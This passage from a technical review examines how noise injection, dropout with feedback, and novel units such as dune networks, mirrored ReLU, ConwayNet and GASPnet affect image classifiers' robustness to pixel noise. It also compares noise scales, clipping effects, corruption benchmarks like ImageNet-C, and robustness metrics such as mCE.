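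Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because it adds a small error to every gradient an attacker follows. He and colleagues suspected that Random Self-Ensemble's gains came mainly from these errors. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise. When Dziedzic and Krishnan tried this with ten draws, Random Self-Ensemble's accuracy fell by about 10% compared with the standard attack, and more draws had little further effect. They concluded that the method hides its gradients to some extent and that averaging only partly recovers them. Hiding gradients gives no protection against a random-noise attack, which doesn't use them.

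### Noise shaped like the expected damage

So far, each random number has been independent of the others. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested structured noise, which is correlated between units. They were inspired by the brain, where cells' responses to the same image vary from one viewing to the next, and this variation is partly correlated between cells.

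The researchers started with a small CNN trained on clean Fashion-MNIST pictures. For each type of damage, such as motion blur, they recorded how the activations after the second convolution differed between clean and damaged pictures. They computed the covariance $C$ of these differences, a table of how much each difference varies and which ones vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the activations, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

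With structured noise, the sensitivity penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j},$$

where $a_i$ are the activations. It now discourages sensitivity mainly in the directions in which the damage moves them. The network can remain sensitive in other directions, which it may need to tell the classes apart.

Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with fully structured noise and 30% without any noise. Independent noise of the same average variance gave 29%, as did noise that matched the variance of each activation but not the correlations. Under a gradient-based attack of strength 0.10, accuracy was 54% with structured noise, 37% with noise that matched only the variances, and 26% with independent noise.

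The structure of the noise added inside the network mattered less when the images were corrupted by noise. Independent noise in the network gave some protection against Gaussian noise, black and white dots, and snow, but little or none against most other natural changes to the image.

The gains from structured noise mostly didn't carry over from one natural change to another. For example, a network prepared for motion blur gained little or nothing against most other natural changes. Noise shaped by one gradient-based attack did help against other attacks, and noise shaped by Gaussian pixel noise helped about as much. Stronger noise in the network also reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

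Although the retraining used only clean pictures, the covariance came from damaged ones. The method therefore needs examples of the damage in advance, and its gains are not evidence that a design can resist new kinds of damage.

### Feedback connections and dropout

*Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of design and training more cleanly. Greco and colleagues tested whether feedback connections, which are common in the brain, make a network more robust. Their small CNNs had three convolutional layers and processed each CIFAR-10 image for ten time steps. Each layer also received its own output from the previous step. In half of the networks, the first layer also received the last layer's output from the previous step. Greco and colleagues widened the layers of the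 networks without this feedback so that all the networks had about 1.6 million parameters.

They trained half of each group with dropout, which sets each unit's output to zero with probability 0.5 during training. The usual implementation doubles the surviving activations to keep the average the same, which makes dropout multiplicative noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. None of the networks saw noisy pictures in training. They trained ten copies of each of the four types, so chance differences between single networks can't easily explain the results.

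On clean pictures, all four types reached about 70% accuracy, and the networks without feedback did slightly better. Greco and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of level 0.8 to between 5% and 95% of the pixels and clipped the result. As the noise increased, feedback made networks trained without dropout less accurate and networks trained with dropout more accurate. Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate. In the idw press release *Brain research* (2026), Greco says the team had expected feedback alone to be enough.

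The noise was new at each of the ten time steps, which makes the task easier than classifying a single noisy picture. Clipping reduces the noise on a mid-grey pixel to a standard deviation of about 0.41, and averaging ten copies would reduce it to 0.13. Part of the benefit may come from better averaging over time, and a test with the same noise at every step would show how much.

The study was published in *Patterns* in 2026. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes further tests from the published version. When the researchers replaced dropout with additive Gaussian noise on the activations, the networks were less robust and feedback no longer gave an advantage. The result therefore applies to dropout, not to noise in general. Leaving dropout on at test time reduced the accuracy of all the networks, and to chance for those trained without it.

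Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout stops units from depending too much on each other, while feedback confines the activity to fewer dimensions. Their measurements only partly support this. In networks with feedback, dropout reduced the number of dimensions in the first layer's combined output for clean and adversarial pictures but increased it for pictures with Gaussian noise. Fewer dimensions therefore can't be the whole reason these networks were more robust to random noise.

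The earlier paper *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) was more favourable to feedback. Its best settings gave feedback a larger role as the noise became more severe, especially in the early layers. However, these settings were tuned for each level of noise, which is a form of exposure to it, and the networks of Greco and colleagues had no such exposure.

### Separating design from exposure

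The effect of exposure to noise is clearest when the design stays fixed and only the training changes. When Qin and Vucinic trained the same design with noise inside the network, its accuracy on MNIST under additive noise rose from 38.7% to 98.4%. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that training mattered similarly when they added noise to the weights of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. A network trained without noise lost almost no accuracy at $\sigma = 0.01$, but at 0.02 its predictions were no better than random. Training with the noise restored the accuracy, and the network then withstood $\sigma = 0.07$, with some loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

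The growth formula predicts this breaking point quite well. The widest kernels in VGG-16 have 4,608 weights, which start training with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/4608} = 0.021$, so noise of 0.02 is about as large as the weights.

A design can also help a network that was not trained with noise. The bilateral filter of Stalder and colleagues helped about as much against Gaussian pixel noise as training with noise did, but the two gains were not additive. Feedback, by contrast, helped only in combination with dropout. Because the effect of a design can depend on the training, a fair test must compare networks with and without the design under each kind of training.

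*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* reports that networks trained on artificial noise also coped somewhat better with other distortions, including real-world visual noise. Training on one type of noise may therefore give a network an advantage on another, even if its design contributes nothing.

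## Changing the units and connections

Some designs change what the units compute or how they connect. Most of their developers say these networks don't need noisy training images, which would be useful when nobody knows in advance what the noise will look like. The strength of the evidence varies considerably across five such designs. All their noise results come from their own developers, and none of the noise tests used ImageNet.

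### Weights as intervals, and rescaled pixels

Xiong and Xiong (2023), in *Noise robust neural network architecture*, replaced each weight of an MLP with an interval $[\Theta_1, \Theta_2]$. They call the result a "dune" network because the intervals drift during training like sand dunes. At every step, the program draws each weight $\theta$ at random from its interval, with all values equally likely. It computes the gradient at the drawn weights and works out the ordinary update $\Delta$ for each one. Then it moves the two ends of the interval:

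$$\Theta_1 \leftarrow \Theta_1 + (1-p)\Delta, \qquad \Theta_2 \leftarrow \Theta_2 + p\Delta, \qquad p = \frac{\theta - \Theta_1}{\Theta_2 - \Theta_1}.$$

The end closer to the drawn value moves further. The width changes by $(2p-1)\Delta$, so the interval widens if the update points away from the interval's middle and narrows if the update points towards the middle. A penalty discourages wide intervals, and a minimum width, 0.15 in the main experiments, keeps them from shrinking to a single number. At test time, the network uses one random draw of all its weights.

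The dune network is a form of noise-injected training, with clean training pictures and strong noise on the weights. The noise is uniform with a width of 0.15, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.043. This is close to the standard deviation with which the first-layer weights of an ordinary MLP for MNIST typically start training, about $\sqrt{2/784} = 0.051$.

For the test, Xiong and Xiong blended each MNIST pixel $x$ with a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and then stretched the result:

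$$x' = \frac{x + \nu U}{\nu + 1}, \qquad x'' = (1 + 2h)\,x' - h.$$

Here $\nu$ is their noise-to-signal ratio and $h$ is a constant the user chooses. With $\nu = 1.5$ and a large enough $h$, a two-layer dune network with 150 hidden units reached about 91% accuracy. It did poorly without the stretching. An ordinary network with the same stretching did only slightly worse than the dune network, so the intervals contributed little.

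The stretching multiplies the noise and the contrast by the same factor, so it doesn't remove any noise. But it does change the brightness. The table shows what the two formulas do to a black background pixel and a white ink pixel.

| Picture | Mean of background | Mean of ink | Contrast | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blended, ν = 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Stretched, h = 1.8 | −0.42 | 1.42 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
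| Stretched, h = 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |

Besides adding random numbers, blending moves every black or white pixel 0.3 towards mid-grey, on average. Over 784 pixels, this systematic change has a length of 8.4, compared with 4.9 for the random part.

Setting $h = \nu/2$ would undo the systematic change exactly, as the last row shows. Xiong and Xiong used 1.8, which overcorrects, but they found that accuracy levelled off as $h$ grew. With the exact correction, the task is to recognise digits of normal contrast at $\sigma = 0.43$. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network that still had 96.9% accuracy at $\sigma = 0.3$, so 91% at $\sigma = 0.43$ is not surprising. Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting the brightness and contrast.

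This explanation works best if the network trained on unstretched digits, but Xiong and Xiong don't make clear whether it did. If they stretched the training digits too, the background and ink would have been at −1.8 and 2.8 in training, and the noisy digits would still have had only 40% of the contrast the network was trained on. A simple control would measure how much the systematic change matters by testing an ordinary network on noise-free digits with the background at 0.3 and the ink at 0.7.

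Xiong and Xiong also write that their method recognizes very noisy digits better than people do. They mark a threshold for human recognition in their results but describe no experiment with human participants.

### Activation functions that suppress large sums

ReLU passes on any positive sum, however unusual it is. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, tried two functions that respond only to sums near zero:

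$$f(a) = e^{-a^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{mReLU}(a) = \max(0,\, 1 - |a|).$$

For a sum of 3, ReLU returns 3, the first function returns 0.0001, and the second, the "mirrored" ReLU, returns 0. The idea came from the outputs of LeNet-5's second convolution, which roughly followed a bell curve on real digits. On pure noise, the outputs mostly fell outside the usual range, yet the network still classified the noise as a digit with about 99% confidence. Suppressing unusual values should prevent such confident mistakes.

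It is less clear why the mirrored ReLU should help with moderate noise. Between −1 and 1, its slope is +1 or −1, so small changes pass through at full strength, as they do in an active ReLU unit. Outside that range the slope is zero, and the unit stops learning from the picture. Zhao and Griffin needed batch normalisation to keep the gradients from vanishing. The mirrored ReLU does prevent activations from overflowing, because its output never exceeds 1.

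The new functions follow each convolution of a small CNN, with one more at the output. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, converted from the reported error rates.

| σ | Plain CNN | CNN with mirrored ReLU and noise training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.05 | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| 0.075 | 64.3% | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 53.9% | 77.0% |
| 0.15 | 34.4% | 70.5% |

The difference of 36 points at $\sigma = 0.15$ is large, but the networks were also trained differently. The one with the mirrored ReLU was trained on pictures with random uniform noise. It also learned to reject noisy copies of the average training picture as nonsense. The plain CNN in the table had neither kind of training. On MNIST, Zhao and Griffin found that the same extra training made even the plain CNN considerably more robust. Training on noise could also explain why accuracy stays flat up to $\sigma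 = 0.1$.

The plain CNN was a weak baseline in other ways. It trained for half as many passes through the data, and its published layer list shows no activation function after any convolution. If the list is complete, the last two convolutions and the first dense layer, with only average pooling between them, amount to a single linear step. We therefore can't tell from the table how much the mirrored ReLU contributes on its own.

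### Residual connections that keep differences from growing

With its skip connection, an ordinary residual block computes $y_{n+1} = y_n + f(y_n)$, where $f$ stands for the block's convolutions, normalisation and ReLUs. Chen, Jin and Shang (2022), in *Zero Stability Well Predicts Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied blocks that also reuse the outputs of earlier blocks:

$$y_{n+1} = \alpha_0 y_n + \alpha_1 y_{n-1} + \alpha_2 y_{n-2} + \beta f(y_n).$$

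Suppose a clean picture and its noisy copy differ by $\delta_n$ after block $n$. Leaving out $f$, the difference follows the same rule,

$$\delta_{n+1} = \alpha_0\delta_n + \alpha_1\delta_{n-1} + \alpha_2\delta_{n-2},$$

and its solutions are generally combinations of powers $\rho^n$, where $\rho$ is a root of

$$\rho^3 = \alpha_0\rho^2 + \alpha_1\rho + \alpha_2.$$

If one root has a magnitude above 1, the difference grows exponentially. For example, setting all three $\alpha$ to 1 gives a root of 1.84, which would enlarge a difference about 200,000-fold over 20 blocks. Chen and colleagues borrow a term from numerical analysis and call a network zero-stable if no root has a magnitude above 1 and any root of magnitude exactly 1 occurs only once. Their preferred coefficients, $\alpha = (1/3,\, 5/9,\, 1/9)$ and $\beta = 16/9$, give roots of 1, −1/3 and −1/3, so one part of the difference keeps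 its size and the rest shrinks quickly.

The condition is only a partial guide, because $f$ can also enlarge differences. An unstable root enlarges the clean signal too, so a growing difference doesn't necessarily lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training 56-layer networks on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with ten sets of coefficients, six of them stable. The table shows their results averaged over the networks in each group.

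| Change to the test pictures | Zero-stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 79.8% |
| Uniform noise on [−0.08, 0] | 87.0% | 67.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.04 | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| All pixels brightened by 0.3 | 88.1% | 69.5% |

Under the uniform noise, the stable networks lost 6.40 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the unstable ones lost 12.38. This noise also darkens the picture by 0.04 on average, but that can't explain much of the loss, because brightening every pixel by 0.3 lowered the stable networks' accuracy by only 5.3 points.

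The unstable networks were already about 14 points worse on clean pictures, so the experiment mainly shows that a bad design is also fragile. An ordinary residual network of the kind Chen and colleagues start from has $\alpha_0 = 1$ and no other $\alpha$, so its only root is 1 and it is already zero-stable, but they left it out of the noise tests. In a rough comparison with other work, their preferred network lost more accuracy. It fell from 94.0% to 74.5% at $\sigma = 0.04$, while the ordinary ResNet-18 of Dziedzic and Krishnan fell from 93.6% to 85.2% under uniform noise of the same level. ResNet-18 is wider and was trained differently, so this doesn't prove that the new connections do harm, but there is no sign that they help.

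Of the five designs, only this one has ImageNet results, and they are for clean images. With 50 layers, the preferred network scored 74.9% and the ordinary residual network scored 74.5%.

### ConwayNet

In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, use a smooth version of such a rule to regulate the layers of a network. They first convert a layer's input and output to a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (alive), which requires a bounded activation function (they use tanh). For each position, $m$ is the average of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. If $z$ is the unit's own output on the same scale, the rule replaces it with

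$$y = \frac{(1-z)\,B(m) + z\,S(m)}{(1-z)^2 + z^2}.$$

The "birth" gate $B$ is highest when $m$ is near 5/8 and the "survival" gate $S$ when $m$ is near 3/8. A unit that is off therefore follows the birth gate, and a unit that is on follows the survival gate. Each gate is a bump made of two sigmoid steps,

$$g_c(m) = \theta\!\left(m - \frac{c - 0.5}{8}\right)\theta\!\left(\frac{c + 0.5}{8} - m\right), \qquad \theta(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15u}},$$

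with $c = 5$ for birth and $c = 3$ for survival. Training adjusts the weights around the rule but can't change the rule itself.

The effect on background noise is clearest in the first layer of their small CNN, which has two convolutions and leaves out the denominator. Where all eight neighbours are black, a unit's output is at most 0.009, whatever its convolution computes. If noise turns one neighbour white, the limit rises only to 0.056. With three white neighbours, as at the edge of a pen stroke, the limit is 0.52. The layer therefore suppresses isolated bright pixels and keeps connected strokes.

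Cohen and Gilmore trained each network with and without the rule on pictures with no added noise. They then tested the networks on five levels each of Gaussian noise ($\sigma$ from 0.08 to 0.38), shot noise, and impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the rule added on average over the 15 tests. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

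| Network | Dataset | Average gain | Range over five pairs of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | MNIST | 14.7 | 13.5 to 15.4 |
| Small CNN | Fashion-MNIST | 17.4 | 15.2 to 19.3 |
| Small CNN | EMNIST | 32.8 | 31.4 to 34.6 |
| Graph network | MNIST | 17.2 | 13.0 to 20.1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.9 |
| Two-layer MLP | MNIST | 5.2 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Two-layer MLP | EMNIST | 0.1 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

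For the small CNN, the gains were far larger than the variation between networks. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by about a point on MNIST and EMNIST and by a few points on Fashion-MNIST. But the wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, gained 0.8 points on clean pictures. On a standard set of noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, with Gaussian noise between $\sigma = 0.04$ and 0.10, the rule raised the ResNet's accuracy from 68.8% to 74.8%.

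The graph network treats each pixel as a node connected to its eight neighbours. The rule raised its accuracy under Gaussian and impulse noise but lowered it under shot noise. Shot noise leaves black pixels black, so the rule has no background noise to remove. It also breaks up the strokes, so their remaining pixels have fewer bright neighbours. The small CNN shows a similar pattern on a public set of distorted MNIST digits. The rule raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 83.5% under impulse noise, but under shot noise the CNN scored 85.0% with or without it.

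#### The rule or the blur

Part of the rule's effect is averaging over neighbouring pixels, so Cohen and Gilmore compared the rule with simpler filters in the small CNN. An input blur replaces most of each unit's output with the neighbour average $m$ from the layer's input. An output blur does the same with neighbours in the layer's output. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, with accuracy under noise averaged over the 15 tests.

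| Version of the small CNN | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.9% | 76.4% |
| Game of Life rule | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Input blur, 90% | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Input blur, 95% | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Output blur, 95% (one network) | 99.2% | 83.4% |

The stronger input blur gives 95% of the rule's gain, but accuracy on clean pictures is slightly lower. Cohen and Gilmore therefore attribute the resistance to noise to the use of the layer's input, not to the birth and survival gates. They value the rule mainly for other effects, such as making the network rely more on the digit than on the background.

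The small CNN also benefits from a correction for changes in brightness and contrast, which the comparison doesn't isolate. Before its first layer applies the rule, the network subtracts the median of the neighbour averages and divides by their largest deviation from that median. The stretching does much the same for the dune network, and the input blur includes the same correction. Testing the correction without any blur or rule would show how much it contributes.

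The MLP has no such correction, and its results suggest that the correction matters. Cohen and Gilmore also tested blends of the picture with uniform noise, using the same formula as Xiong and Xiong. Averaged over all blends, the rule lowered the MLP's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the dataset, but raised the small CNN's by 9 to 25. At the dune network's ratio of 1.5, the black background brightens to 0.3, close to the survival point of 3/8. The survival gate rises from 0.009 to about 0.40, so the MLP's first layer no longer suppresses the background.

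#### Matched accuracy or equal training

Even the MLP's gain of 5.2 points on MNIST depends on how long the networks train. The rule lowers the MLP's accuracy on clean pictures, so Cohen and Gilmore compared the MLP with and without the rule at equal clean accuracy. They trained both versions from the same starting weights until each reached a target slightly below the best clean accuracy that the version with the rule could reach. The plain MLP learns faster, so it stops training earlier.

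Stopping early puts the plain MLP at a disadvantage because its resistance to noise improves with training. On MNIST, noise lowered its accuracy by about 13 points after 10 passes through the data but by only 4.5 after 500. The MLP with the rule lost more accuracy to noise as training continued. On KMNIST, for example, the drop grew from 2.1 to 6.2 points as clean accuracy rose and noisy accuracy stayed nearly constant. By 200 to 500 passes, the plain MLP had the smaller drop on MNIST, KMNIST and EMNIST. In a separate comparison on MNIST with equal training, the plain MLP scored 97.1% in noise and the MLP with the rule scored 85.2%.

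Comparing models at equal clean accuracy is a reasonable way to test whether robustness merely reflects better learning. But someone who wants the most accurate classifier for noisy digits would train the plain MLP for longer.

Cohen and Gilmore acknowledge that they chose the rule and several settings while working on the same families of datasets, without keeping a separate one for the final test. Cohen has a patent application pending on the method. Their code is public for noncommercial use, so others can test the method independently. Extending the design to ImageNet may take more than computing power, because the brightness correction assumes that most of the picture is a uniform background. The wide ResNet avoids this problem by applying the rule only to learned features, but its gains are smaller.

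### GASPnet

The last design changes the strength of connections while the network looks at a picture. Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues (2025), in *GASPnet*, took the idea from a theory in neuroscience, according to which brain cells that respond to the same object fire in synchrony. In their CNN, each position in a layer has a phase $\phi$, an angle like that of a clock hand. The signal from a position with phase $\phi_1$ to one with phase $\phi_2$ in the next layer is multiplied by

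$$1 + \alpha\cos(\phi_2 - \phi_1).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the value they used for noisy digits, equal phases double the signal and opposite phases block it. The phases start at random and change over six time steps:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j r_{ij}\sin(\phi_j - \phi_i)}{\sum_j |r_{ij}|}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the speed. The coupling $r_{ij}$ uses learned weights to measure how well the activations at two positions match. Positive coupling pulls the two positions' phases together, and negative coupling pushes them apart. If the parts of one digit end up in phase with each other and out of phase with the background, background noise affects the digit's features less.

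Alamia and colleagues trained GASPnet on clean pictures with two MNIST digits each and tested it with Gaussian noise from $\sigma = 0.15$ to 0.6. They compared it with an ordinary CNN with about the same number of parameters and trained ten copies of each. Both networks came close to 100% on clean pictures. In noise, GASPnet improved from step to step, and from the third step on it was significantly more accurate than the ordinary CNN at every level of Gaussian noise. When random pixels turned black or white, it was significantly better in the last three steps at the three highest of five noise levels (6% to 20% of the pixels). They report the results as curves and significance tests, without a table of accuracies.

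GASPnet's improvement over time is more convincing than that of the feedback networks of Greco and colleagues, which received new noise at every step. Alamia and colleagues describe GASPnet's process for a single presentation of a picture, so the network apparently can't gain by averaging several noisy copies.

However, GASPnet's training, unlike the ordinary CNN's, included masks that marked which pixels belonged to which digit, and a second loss that encouraged the network to give each digit its own phase. Without this loss, GASPnet was significantly less accurate at most noise levels. It also processes each picture several times, while the ordinary CNN does so once. A fairer comparison would be with a CNN that learned from the same masks, for instance through an extra output that marks the digits, and used the same amount of computation.

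## Comparing noise results across MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet

Two research groups can both report accuracy at σ = 0.1 even though one used more than four times as much noise as the other, if one adds the noise to pixels between 0 and 1 and the other adds it after rescaling them. Clipping and how the results are averaged cause further differences.

### One noise level on several scales

Standardising the pixels before the first layer also divides the noise by the scaling constant $s$, usually the standard deviation of the training pixels. The middle column of the table converts $\sigma = 0.1$ to the common scales. The last column shows how much noise someone adds by entering 0.1 on each scale, measured on pixels from 0 to 1.

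| Scale | σ = 0.1 becomes | Entering 0.1 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 25.5 | 0.0004 |
| Pixels from −1 to 1 (s = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Standardised MNIST (s ≈ 0.31) | 0.32 | 0.031 |
| Standardised CIFAR-10 (s ≈ 0.25) | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Standardised ImageNet (s ≈ 0.225) | 0.44 | 0.023 |

Even on the same scale, a given noise level hides more of a low-contrast picture than of a high-contrast one. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the clean pixels divided by $\sigma^2$, accounts for this difference. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the ratio is $0.31^2/0.1^2 = 9.6$, or 9.8 decibels. At the same noise level, a photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels.

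Some definitions of the signal-to-noise ratio use the mean squared pixel value instead of the variance. This reverses the order, giving the digit a ratio of 11 and the photograph 24. The variance is the better choice because the mean squared value gives even a blank grey picture a high ratio.

Neither version predicts accuracy across datasets. The MNIST network of Ford and colleagues still classified 96.9% of digits correctly at $\sigma = 0.3$, where the variance ratio is about 1.1. The accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 network had already fallen to 70.7% at $\sigma = 0.058$, even though a photograph with the contrast given above has a ratio of 12 at that noise level. A digit's strokes are large and stand out fully from the background, while the difference between a cat and a dog may depend on faint details.

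### What clipping does to the noise

Most experiments clip noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1, so the noise in the picture is weaker than the stated $\sigma$. The table shows the effect of clipping on single pixels. The middle row is for the strongest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet benchmark described below, and the last row is for the strongest that Cohen and Gilmore used.

| σ before clipping | Mean of a black pixel | Noise level, black pixel | Noise level, mid-grey pixel | Contrast between black and white |
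|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The noise level after clipping never exceeds 0.5, however large $\sigma$ becomes. As $\sigma$ grows without bound, every pixel becomes black or white with equal probability, regardless of its original value, so accuracy still falls to chance.

Clipping has to come before standardisation. Standardised MNIST pixels range from about −0.42 (black) to 2.82 (white), so clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 removes more than two thirds of the contrast, even without noise.

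### MNIST-C, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Standard sets of corrupted test images avoid some of these problems. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. Three of the 15 are noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse. The others are blurs, weather effects and digital changes such as lower contrast. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Both also include speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels, as an extra corruption for tuning a method before the final test.

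The severities of the two sets don't match. The settings below come from yamle, a software package that includes code adapted from the benchmark. Shot noise depends on brightness, so the table gives its standard deviation on a mid-grey pixel, before clipping. For impulse noise, the table gives the share of values that turn black or white.

| Severity | Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian σ, ImageNet-C | Shot, CIFAR-10-C | Shot, ImageNet-C | Impulse, CIFAR-10-C | Impulse, ImageNet-C |
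|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 7% | 27% |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than the second level in ImageNet-C. Cohen and Gilmore tested their wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures with both sets of severities. With their rule, the network averaged about 78% accuracy over severities 1 to 5 of the three noise types in CIFAR-10-C. A copy trained for a quarter as long, with nearly the same clean accuracy, averaged 39% over severities 1 to 5 of ImageNet-C.

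ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, which alters the noise slightly, so anyone who generates new noise in memory runs a slightly different test. According to the benchmark's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, users should download the finished pictures.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies a similar set of 15 corruptions to MNIST, with one severity each. The set includes shot and impulse noise but no Gaussian noise. Cohen and Gilmore found by measurement that its shot noise is as strong as severity 5 in ImageNet-C and its impulse noise as strong as severity 4.

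A shared test set makes it possible to compare networks from different papers, and the result here is sobering:

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, Mu and Gilmer | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| Plain CNN, Cohen and Gilmore | 98.9% | 85.0% | 41.7% |
| The same CNN with the Game of Life rule | 98.6% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

The rule doubled accuracy under impulse noise, but an ordinary CNN from 2019 that did not use the rule did even better. The plain network in the second row was unusually fragile, so a more robust design may gain much less from the rule.

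### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C results usually appear as a mean corruption error (mCE). For each type of damage $c$, the errors of a classifier $f$ at the five severities are added up and divided by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \mathrm{CE}_c.$$

Corruption error (CE) divides a model's error rate by AlexNet's on the same type of damage, which keeps difficult types from dominating the average. It is easy to misread as a plain error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a CE of 80% for ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. If AlexNet gets 90% of those pictures wrong, ResNet-50 gets 72% wrong, so its accuracy is 28%, not 20%.

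Noise makes up only a fifth of the mCE, so a model can improve its score without handling noise any better. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C pictures, which is another reason to treat mCE scores with caution. The paper takes the AlexNet errors for its mCE from another study, but it also reports the plain average error, which doesn't depend on them.

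Relative mCE subtracts the error on clean pictures from each error on damaged pictures, for both the classifier and AlexNet. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged pictures but loses slightly more accuracy to the damage.

Relative mCE becomes unstable when a corruption barely lowers the baseline's accuracy. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer used their simple CNN as the baseline, and brightening the digits lowered its accuracy by only 1.9 points. The same change lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy by 88 points, to 10.4%, which is about chance. That network's relative error for brightness is therefore 4,636%, which contributes 309 of the 579 percentage points in its relative mCE. On shot noise, the same network was almost as accurate as the baseline.

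### Scores of recent models

Recent papers rarely give separate noise scores for large models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models, many pretrained on huge collections of web images. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even as the damage worsened, but this average combines noise with all other types of damage. The average also comes from an easier version with 16 broad classes, where chance is about 6%.

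Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on web images handle unfamiliar distortions, because those images already include noisy and blurred ones. They designed six stranger distortions, such as mosaics and bent vertical strips, and the models' scores varied far more on these than on ImageNet-C. None of the six is random pixel noise, so the new benchmark can't replace the noise part of ImageNet-C.

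Cohen and Gilmore (2026) report separate scores for different types of noise on CIFAR-10-C, though their wide ResNet has only 2.3 million parameters. Without the rule, it scored 91.0% on clean pictures, 68.8% with Gaussian noise, 74.5% with shot noise and 76.3% with impulse noise. The best recent figure on ImageNet is 77.5%, which Kim and colleagues measured with their own noise levels, not with ImageNet-C.

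### Five measures for two invented models

Researchers also disagree on what to calculate from the accuracies. Suppose two classifiers for ten classes have these results:

| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 10% |

Three other models score 85%, 80% and 75% on clean pictures and 40%, 65% and 35% at $\sigma = 0.1$. The measures at $\sigma = 0.1$, with the midpoint noise level read off the whole curve, are:

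| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy | 60% | 45% | A |
| Points lost | 30 | 25 | B |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 67% | 64% | A |
| Change in rank | 1st to 2nd | 5th to 3rd | B |
| Midpoint noise level | 0.125 | 0.15 | B |

If the noise level is known to be $\sigma = 0.1$, model A is the right choice because it classifies more pictures correctly. The curves cross at $\sigma = 0.15$, and model B is better above that level. The rank change is the least useful measure because it depends on which other models are included in the comparison, as with the vision transformers with large patches.

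For a single type of noise, corruption error always ranks models in the same order as noisy accuracy averaged over the severities, and relative corruption error always ranks them in the same order as accuracy points lost. The choice between the two measures therefore often determines which model ranks first.

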